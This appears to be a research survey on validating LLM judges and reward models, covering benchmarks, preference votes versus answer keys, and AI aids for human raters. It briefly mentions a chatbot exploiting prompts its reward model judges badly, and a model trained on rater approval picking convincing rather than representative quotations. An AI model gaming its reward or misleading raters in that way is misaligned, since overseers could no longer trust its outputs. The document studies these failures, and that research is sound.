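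If the test uses only this comparison, a judge can score well without finding errors. The plain answer is always correct, so a judge that picked the shorter answer would score about 96%. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and fitted a formula that predicted the correct choice from these comparisons. On new pairs from the same set, the average score rose from 65.1% to 94.4%. The formula could have achieved this by learning to prefer plain answers, without getting better at finding errors. If the test used all nine comparisons, a fixed preference for plain answers would lower the score on some pairs as much as it raised it on others.

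### One correct answer among four

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, covered chat, reasoning and safety, but soon became too easy in some areas. *JudgeBench* reports that the best reward models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and code pairs, but only 64% on JudgeBench. The paper suggests that reward models may have seen some of the RewardBench material in training.

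*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people rather than reusing those from existing tests. It has 1,865 cases, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists under factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every category except ties, a judge has to pick the one good answer out of four.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because judges now pick from four answers instead of two, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. A judge that prefers the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. That is a drop of 17 points without harder questions.

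When Cao and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026, they had judges compare only two answers at a time. Kimi K3 scored 94.4%, and Gemma 4 31B and the largest Qwen3.5 model each scored 94.0%. By the same rough calculation, 94.4% on pairs corresponds to about 84% with four answers. The benchmark can still distinguish weak judges from strong ones, but it has little room left to show differences among the best.

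### Judging a question you can't answer

It seems easier to recognise a correct solution than to find one. To test this, the *JudgeBench* researchers had four models solve the problems they had judged:

| Model | Maths, solved | Maths, judged | Coding, solved | Coding, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
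| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Averaged over all four subjects, each model's scores for judging and solving were similar, and the researchers concluded that judging ability depends closely on solving ability. The comparison slightly favours judging, since a judge can score 25% by guessing at random, while a model that guesses the solution to a contest problem will almost always fail. This may explain some of judging's advantage in maths. It also makes judging's shortfall in coding more striking, because the models often wrote a working program but failed to recognise one. They could only read the two programs, whereas a judge with a tool to run them could test them.

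Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same connection using expert labels. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers, then judged whether 1,200 answers from various models to these and to hard MT-Bench questions were correct. Model judges agreed with the experts more closely than other automatic methods did, but they graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. They graded better when given a correct reference answer.

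High accuracy on easy questions can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge grades 95% of answers correctly on questions it can solve and 60% on questions it can't. If a developer validates it on 100 questions, of which it can solve 80, its overall accuracy is 88%. If the developer then uses it on harder questions, of which it can solve only 20 in 100, its accuracy falls to 67%.

The effect is strongest when the judge cannot know the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used 755 questions about statistics calculated from a dataset on perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and reached a kappa of 0.557. Raw agreement would mean little here because only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a judge could match the key on nearly 80% by rejecting everything.

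Judges can err towards acceptance as well as rejection. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. Whether a judge accepts or rejects a claim it can't verify probably depends on the model, the prompt and how plausible the claim sounds.

References bring their own errors. The same paper found that judges mark down correct answers that the references omit, and that averaging several judges doesn't help because they all share this fault. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers, and agreed with human raters on 88.3%. Nearly all its errors were in the same direction:

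| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, partly because it marked down answers that were accurate but not specific enough. It rated GPT-4o's answers correct 62% of the time, while the human raters did so 72% of the time. A developer who wanted to avoid approving false legal information might prefer this strict judge, but its accuracy figure would be misleading.

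Reference answers help most with a fixed set of test questions, where experts need to write them only once. They don't help a judge that grades answers to whatever users ask, because nobody has written reference answers to those questions in advance.

### Do votes and answer keys pick the same judges?

Cao and colleagues tested all 21 judges against both votes and correctness labels, so their figures show how much the choice of labels matters. The table gives the percentage of labels that some of the judges matched:

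| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, plain correct answer | RewardBench 2, pairs | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 94.4 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3 | 80.4 | 93.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4 | 62.6 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9 | 46.9 | 81.4 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 58.4 | 64.3 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 |
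| Average of all 21 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Ranking all 21 judges by JudgeBench score and by agreement with Arena votes gives a correlation of about 0.76, so agreement with votes can be used to identify very weak judges, such as the smallest Qwen model. JudgeBench has a higher correlation, about 0.93, with a set of pairs of correct and incorrect answers from another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

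The votes are much less useful for choosing among competent judges. Gemma 3 27B leads Qwen3.5-122B by 1.2 points on Arena votes, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 votes. But Qwen leads by 21 points on JudgeBench and by more than 33 on the RM-Bench pairs. A developer who relied on the votes might reasonably pick Gemma because it is smaller and cheaper to run, and would get a judge that chooses the wrong answer about half the time when that answer is well formatted.

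Judges' agreement with the human votes from MT-Bench has a correlation of about −0.1 with their JudgeBench scores, and Gemma 3 27B ranks first of the 21 judges on this agreement. But most of the judges matched only 50% to 70% of the votes, whereas GPT-4 matched 85% in 2023 when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties. Cao and colleagues let judges call ties but kept only pairs with a human winner, so cautious judges may have lost points for calling close cases a tie. The negative correlation may therefore come from the set-up, so it isn't good evidence that better judges agree less with people.

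When the formula with 87 qualities was fitted to Arena votes, it predicted new votes better than the judges' own verdicts did (63.8% against 60.4% on average). Fitted to JudgeBench instead, it did slightly worse than the verdicts (70.9% against 73.2%), and Kimi K3's score fell from 93.5% with its verdicts to 80.5% with the formula. A weighted checklist seems to capture much of what voters respond to, but it can't replace working through a hard problem. The judges also disagreed about correctness more than about most other qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time.

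### What the answer keys miss

All of the JudgeBench questions have an answer that a program can check, and about 90% of the RM-Bench prompts concern maths, code or safety. Many everyday requests have no such answer. A judge that can detect a flaw in a proof may still fail to detect that a summary leaves out the main point. Even within RM-Bench, Skywork's average accuracy was 95.7% in safety but 54.5% in code.

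A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model that has ruled out all but two options will guess right about half the time. JudgeBench probably contains an unusually high share of these lucky guesses, because it keeps only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. If the reasoning in both answers is bad and one happens to end on the right letter, a judge that reads carefully has little basis for preferring it.

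*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of how language models handle a graduate economics exam, grades the final answer separately from the reasoning. The judge sees the verified answer and a worked solution. It marks whether the final answer is correct, whether there is an explanation, whether the reasoning is equivalent to the worked solution, and whether that reasoning supports the final answer. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on the correctness of the final answer in 97.6% of 2,634 responses. Judges who have the same answer key should agree this often, but their agreement doesn't show whether the key is right.

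Wrong answer keys matter more as judges improve. Kimi K3 missed about ten of the 154 JudgeBench pairs, and a few wrong labels could account for many of those misses. JudgeBench's method removes some questions with wrong keys. If the model always gives the true answer to such a question, the checker marks every attempt as incorrect and JudgeBench drops the question. Ambiguous questions are more likely to stay in, since a model may answer them differently on different attempts.

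The questions have also been public for years. *JudgeBench* uses some sources because they regularly add new problems, but this helps only until developers train newer models on those problems. Some of the progress since 2024 may therefore come from memorization. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying the same procedure to new questions and having a stronger model write the answers.

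## Should a judge be validated on preference, correctness or both?

An answer key can test whether a judge recognises a correct proof. Requests such as a wedding speech have no answer key, so readers' opinions may be the only labels available. But people's opinions can be unstable, and a judge that matches them may still miss errors. One group has tested both kinds of label by training chatbots with different reward models and comparing the results.

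### The case for votes

Many requests have no single correct answer, even on Search Arena, where people look things up. Other questions have several correct answers. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has a category for these, with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A correctness label can rule out "brown", but it can't distinguish "red" from "green". The choice between colours is unimportant, but it matters when a chatbot gives two accurate explanations of a mortgage and the reader can follow only one.

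Validating a judge on correctness also requires deciding what counts as correct. For one category, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u. They point out that it isn't clear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that doesn't. To avoid this problem, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model and dropped the constraints that damaged the answers most. They also left subjective matters out of their safety questions. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean the judge is never tested on cases where people would disagree.

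The person who asks a question knows things that an outside expert who sees only the prompt doesn't, such as which answer suits them. If a nurse and a ten-year-old both ask how vaccines work and see the same two accurate answers, they may pick different ones and both be right. Clarity and tone are part of what makes an answer useful, so a vote that rewards them isn't necessarily mistaken.

Validating on preference also has practical advantages. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided expert annotators and model judges because either could introduce biases. They instead used Arena votes from 6,120 people, which kept any one person's taste from dominating but didn't protect against preferences that most voters share. They can also collect new votes whenever models or tastes change.

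### Does a vote express a stable preference?

All of these arguments assume that voters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that voters often may not have one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or gave different answers when the wording changed. Raters may also understand a word like "helpful" differently, with one consistently taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

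Ghafouri and colleagues take some of their evidence from PRISM, a collection of rated conversations from 2023. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as responses without any real preference behind them. This was their own interpretation, and because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the cases can't show how common the problem is. PRISM participants also rated several answers to a prompt, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other answers shown with it.

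Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result uses a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the prompts. An appendix gives lower figures. In simulations with panels of five raters, 17 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but only the 17 changes result from removing inconsistent raters.

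The definition of inconsistency is also debatable. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of prompts

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme does not help predict the person's score. But prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, since the dataset deliberately ranges from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who judges only by severity would have a ratio near 1 and count as inconsistent, while someone who scores every prompt about child harm 100 would look consistent on that theme. Almost two thirds of the prompts also come from the three middle levels of harm, so many scores may be close enough to the cut-off of 50 for a small shift to reverse the verdict.

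A comparison of different wordings is more convincing. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These results concern values and harm rather than facts, and the PluriHarms raters scored prompts without seeing any answers, so the 18.6% does not estimate how many arena votes are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Missed factual errors are a separate problem, because a voter can have a stable preference for accurate answers and still overlook a wrong date.

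Developers who collect votes can cheaply check how stable the votes are by showing raters some items twice. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Which labels predict a good chatbot?

If a developer wants a judge for training, the most direct test is to train with it and see whether the chatbot improves. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models and checked which cheaper tests could have predicted the results. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts:

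- The preference part contains 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 models.
- The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from one model, and a program has marked every answer as correct or incorrect.

To train the chatbots, the researchers collected 8,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer each one 16 times. Each reward model scored the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired the answer it scored highest with one of the others, and trained a copy of Llama to make the top answer more likely and the other less likely, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They entered the nine chatbots in Arena along with unaltered Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

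The best chatbot scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best should beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot that scored slightly lower than the untrained Llama it started from, which scored 1178, although those differences are within the margin of error.

Agreement with individual votes predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. Accuracy on the correctness part also predicted the scores, and maths was the most useful of the five subjects. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.60 between average correctness accuracy and Arena score.

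With only nine chatbots, these two numbers are hard to tell apart. The true correlation behind the 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject, and the best of them will look good partly by luck.

How closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome of training, though developers often advertise judges with this statistic. Frick and colleagues suggest that rankings are too coarse, since training depends on how a reward model judges individual answers. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories also tended to predict the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because a chatbot can exploit any type of prompt that its reward model judges badly.

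Scores on RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the outcome. This doesn't show that a high RewardBench score harms a chatbot, because the researchers chose popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and the remaining differences in their scores may mean little. Correctness labels can still predict the outcome, as those in PPE did. RewardBench contains some errors that people or models inserted on purpose, whereas the errors in PPE arose naturally. Malik and colleagues later found that reward models have more trouble with natural errors, so a test built on inserted errors may be too easy.

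### Why this test can't choose between the targets

The outcome in this experiment was a set of Arena votes, and the preference labels and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from Arena. If voters like a certain style, a reward model that gives that style higher scores will agree with their votes and also train a chatbot they like.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose reward models vary equally in two unrelated abilities, recognising correct answers (c) and recognising the style voters like (s). Training passes both on to the chatbot.

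| Test of the reward model | Correlation if voters score the chatbot (c + s) | Correlation if an answer key scores the chatbot (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with votes (c + s) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on correct answers (c) | 0.71 | 1 |

Both columns have the same reward models and chatbots. They differ only in how the researcher measures success, and that determines which test looks better. The experiment by Frick and colleagues corresponds to the left column. It is the right experiment for a company that wants a popular chatbot, which is the goal they set, but it can't show that votes are the better target for a company that wants an accurate chatbot.

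The success of the correctness labels is harder to explain by shared taste, because voters didn't produce them. When the researchers scored the chatbots with style control, the correlations fell slightly for the preference part and stayed the same for the correctness part. We'd expect this if part of the advantage of votes came from style, but the change was small.

### Measuring success without votes

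Malik and colleagues used an outcome closer to the right column. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a small model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks and a reward model picked one, and then scored those picks. Six of the benchmarks have checkable answers, while the seventh, AlpacaEval, relies on a model judge. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores picked better answers in maths and code.

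The test behind the 0.87 correlation favours correctness labels in much the same way as the PPE experiment favours votes, so the result isn't evidence that correctness labels beat votes. Picking a correct answer out of four on a benchmark is very similar to picking one out of 16 afterwards. A high correlation is also easier to reach with 113 reward models of widely varying quality than with nine good ones.

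A fairer comparison would test both kinds of label against the same outcome. Malik and colleagues published enough scores to calculate this for 14 of the reward models they trained, leaving out three weak ones trained on reversed labels. The last column shows what happened when they used the same reward models for PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward model scores a chatbot's new answers throughout training:

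| Test of the reward model | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with results after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, Arena votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

Agreement with votes predicted the best-of-16 results as well as correctness did, even though those results depended mostly on correct answers. This favours votes, and probably reflects general ability, since a stronger reward model tends to do better on any reasonable test. But the 14 reward models came from one laboratory, which built them on a few related base models and two collections of training data. They may not have differed much in how strongly they favoured style, in which case the comparison would miss cases where the two targets conflict. With so few models, the differences between the rows are also uncertain.

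The negative numbers in the last column come from five reward models that didn't match the chatbot in training, either because they were built on a different base model or because they had learned from different prompts. They don't show that better judges make worse chatbots. Three of the five had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all, at 69.5 to 72.6, but the chatbots trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 54.1 before training. The nine matching reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet the chatbots trained with them all had similar averages, between 59.5 and 60.7. Neither preference nor correctness labels would have revealed the mismatch, so a judge chosen for training also needs a trial run with the model it will train.

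### Can consistency replace human labels?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid choosing between preference and correctness by checking whether a judge contradicts itself. Their test, SAGE, released in December 2025, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 verdicts. A full run costs less than $7.

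SAGE measures two kinds of contradiction. For the first, it calculates the share of pairs on which the verdict doesn't reverse when the answers swap places. For the second, it calculates the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits, so at least one verdict must be wrong.

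On a harder set, in which one model wrote all six answers to each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and GPT-5 Chat on 44%. About 4.1 of Gemini's 30 verdicts per question would have to change for them to fit a ranking. If the answers have a true order of quality, at least 14% of Gemini's verdicts must therefore be wrong.

Consistency is only a minimum requirement. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, because any set of answers can be ranked by length. It would get a perfect score on SAGE however many of its verdicts were wrong. A judge that always preferred the worse answer would also get a perfect score, as would any reward model that gives each answer a fixed score, including reward models that are easily misled by style.

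Feng and colleagues nevertheless call SAGE a robust proxy for accuracy. Across 13 judges, its scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on RewardBench 2. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. So SAGE may help to sort general models by ability, but the correlation doesn't show that making a particular judge more consistent will make it more accurate. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% when judges wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair, but criteria that reward length could have the same effect.

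They also tested 20 graduate students, who were inconsistent on 33% of the harder pairs. But they gave the two orders of a pair to different students, so this figure measures disagreement between people, who may have different tastes, whereas each model was compared with itself. The result supports the view that human labels are noisy, but it can't show that Gemini is more consistent than a person.

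Consistency is still worth checking, since a judge that changes its verdict with the order of the answers must be wrong some of the time. This test can rule out bad judges with very little effort, but approving a good one requires knowing which answers are right or which ones people prefer.

### Reporting both targets by task

The scores from Frick and colleagues already show what a report on both targets could look like. The table gives the percentage of labels that five judges matched. Guessing would score 50%:

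| Judge | Arena votes | General knowledge | Maths | Graduate science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.5 | 71 | 81 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 68 | 71 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 73 | 73 | 56 | 58 | 56 |

These judges date from 2024, but they illustrate the problem. All five score within three points of each other when measured against human votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Athene-RM-70B, a reward model, by seven points in maths but trails it by 14 in code, where Claude does little better than guessing. Their averages over the five subjects are 68% and 69%, so a single correctness score would hide these differences just as the votes do.

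For other kinds of request, a developer would have to decide which label matters most. One reasonable division would be:

| Task | Main label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and single facts | Answer key or unit tests | Votes between two correct answers |
| Explanations and summaries | Expert check of the claims | Votes from the people who asked |
| Creative writing | Votes from the people who asked | Whether the answer follows explicit instructions |
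| Medical or legal advice | Verdicts from specialists | Users' votes on clarity |
| Contested questions of value | The full spread of ratings | The same raters' scores on repeated items |

Each figure should come with the number of pairs and the rate at which the human raters agreed with each other. If two readers agree on only 67% of pairs of poems, a judge that matches 65% of votes may be close to the best possible result, but 65% would be poor on unit-tested programs.

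If the two kinds of label come from different pairs, as they do in PPE, even this report can't show what a judge does when voters prefer the wrong answer. PPE's vote pairs have no correctness labels, and nobody voted on its correctness pairs. To find out, a developer could ask people to vote on some pairs with a known correct answer, then report the judge's accuracy separately for the pairs voters got right and those they got wrong. Accuracy will probably be lower on the second group, because errors that fool people are often hard for models to detect too. But a judge that falls from 90% to 30% is doing worse than guessing on the pairs voters got wrong, which suggests that it shares their preferences and not merely that the questions are difficult.

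## Do sources, search and AI critiques help human raters catch errors?

Crowd raters probably miss many factual errors because checking takes time. Developers can do part of the checking for them by providing quotations from sources, search results, a model's list of possible flaws, or a model's verdict with its reasons. Each has helped in at least one experiment. But raters repeat a model's mistakes more often when the model supplies more of the conclusion, and labels that repeat those mistakes are a poor test of a model judge.

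### Quotations next to the answer

In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected passages to back up its answers. Raters who compared two of its answers saw these passages and judged claims largely by whether the passages supported them. In 2022 DeepMind built GopherCite, which attached word-for-word quotations to its answers. Raters assessed whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotations supported it.

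Quotations mean that raters don't have to search for a source. A rater who doesn't know when a bridge opened can see in a few seconds whether the quoted sentence gives the same year as the answer.

A supported claim can still be false, though, as the GopherCite paper stresses. The quoted page may be wrong, outdated or satirical, or the next sentence on the page may contradict the quotation. If an answer claims that a supplement cures insomnia and accurately quotes the manufacturer, a rater who only compares the claim with the quotation will accept it. The model also chooses what to quote, and the WebGPT paper warns that a model trained on raters' approval could learn to pick convincing passages over representative ones. Quotations also help only if raters read them. In Search Arena's votes, irrelevant citations did almost as well as supporting ones, which suggests that many people don't read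 them.

### Search results or an explanation

A model can also read the sources for the rater and explain what they show. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with showing raters the sources themselves. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true.

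One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. A third group saw a short explanation and verdict from ChatGPT, which had read the same passages. The fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments:

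| Raters saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59 | 61 | 49 | – |
| Passages | 73 | 79 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77 | 87 | 43 | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69 | 73 | 56 | – |

(The two approximate figures follow from the next two columns, since ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.)

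People who read ChatGPT's explanation were as accurate overall as people who read the passages and took less than half as long, so a developer judging by overall accuracy and time would choose the explanation. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than guessing, and worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. When they correctly overruled ChatGPT, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted its own verdict. Newer models probably make that mistake less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch.

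Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. If every claim were equally hard and raters judged independently, the majority of three raters shown passages would be right on about 56% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, slightly more than a single rater. The majority of three raters shown explanations would be right on only 28%, because most raters make the same mistake.

Passages had an advantage in this experiment because they came from Wikipedia, as did the claims, and for 81.5% of the claims the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence. A search of the open web may turn up less evidence, or pages that are wrong. The groups were also small, so the 77% for passages and explanation together isn't reliably better than the 73% for passages alone.

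### Giving people the uncertain cases

If a model checks facts well, a person doesn't need to confirm every verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether people should decide only the cases where the model's confidence is low. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

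The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain what they showed and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 40 remaining runs, the confidence was 60%.

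Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd raters working without its help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the crowd majority on 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest gave a combined accuracy of

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%

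where 92.4% is the AI's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences, as implied by the published figures. The improvement over the AI alone is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then gave new groups of about 72 raters different parts of the AI's output. All the raters could do their own research online. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences:

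| Raters saw | All uncertain sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with selected quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. Search results without them made almost no difference (68.7% accuracy), so selecting quotations seems to matter.

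Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, which they define as doing worse with help than without it on cases the AI gets wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score had the same effect, but smaller. Raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings in the instructions and on the screen that it could be mistaken. In a follow-up, offering a bonus of an hour's pay to raters who reached 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

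These results give an estimate of how often the AI must be right for its verdict to be worth showing. Compared with quotations alone, the full output gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. It therefore helps overall only if the AI is right on more than 19/(19 + 7), or roughly three quarters, of the cases that raters see. The figures from Si and colleagues give a similar threshold of about 70% for choosing explanations over passages. If raters see only the cases in which the AI is unsure, its accuracy will often fall below that threshold, as it did here.

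Majority votes from raters who saw quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. However, that round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, and raters improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer measurably helped, and seeing the full output with a confidence score lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 27%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice rather than from the quotations. A developer who employs the same raters for months may gain more from training them than from giving them an assistant.

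### Critiques

A critique points out a possible flaw for the rater to check, but may not judge the whole answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people were asked to find every flaw they could in a summary of one aspect of a long text, such as a story's setting. Some also saw up to eight flaws suggested by a model, which they could adopt with one click and edit.

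With suggestions, people reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They reported flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without suggestions, and the average quality score they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These results alone don't show that they judged the summaries better, because someone who accepted every suggestion without checking it would also report more flaws.

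The researchers therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Each writer later checked whether others had found it, and whether the other flaws they reported were real:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws reported per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |
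| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

(The numbers of invalid flaws follow from the other figures.)

The suggestions helped people find real flaws, but false alarms rose at least as fast. People still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Across all the summaries, reports of minor flaws and missing information increased most, while reports of factual inaccuracies increased less. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, as in a preference vote, but found that harder to work with.

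Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of each program, partly by whether the critique mentioned the inserted bug. Because they knew of an error to look for, they didn't have to rely on how convincing a critique sounded.

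The researchers tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

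Neither set of bugs is representative of the errors that raters miss. People made up the inserted bugs, and someone had, by definition, already caught the natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the natural bugs were easier to spot and less severe than the inserted ones.

CriticGPT also invented far more problems and made far more trivial complaints than the contractors did, though fewer than ChatGPT. The researchers could adjust this by having the model write many critiques and choosing among them using a reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones.

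Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams compared with each working alone as follows:

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

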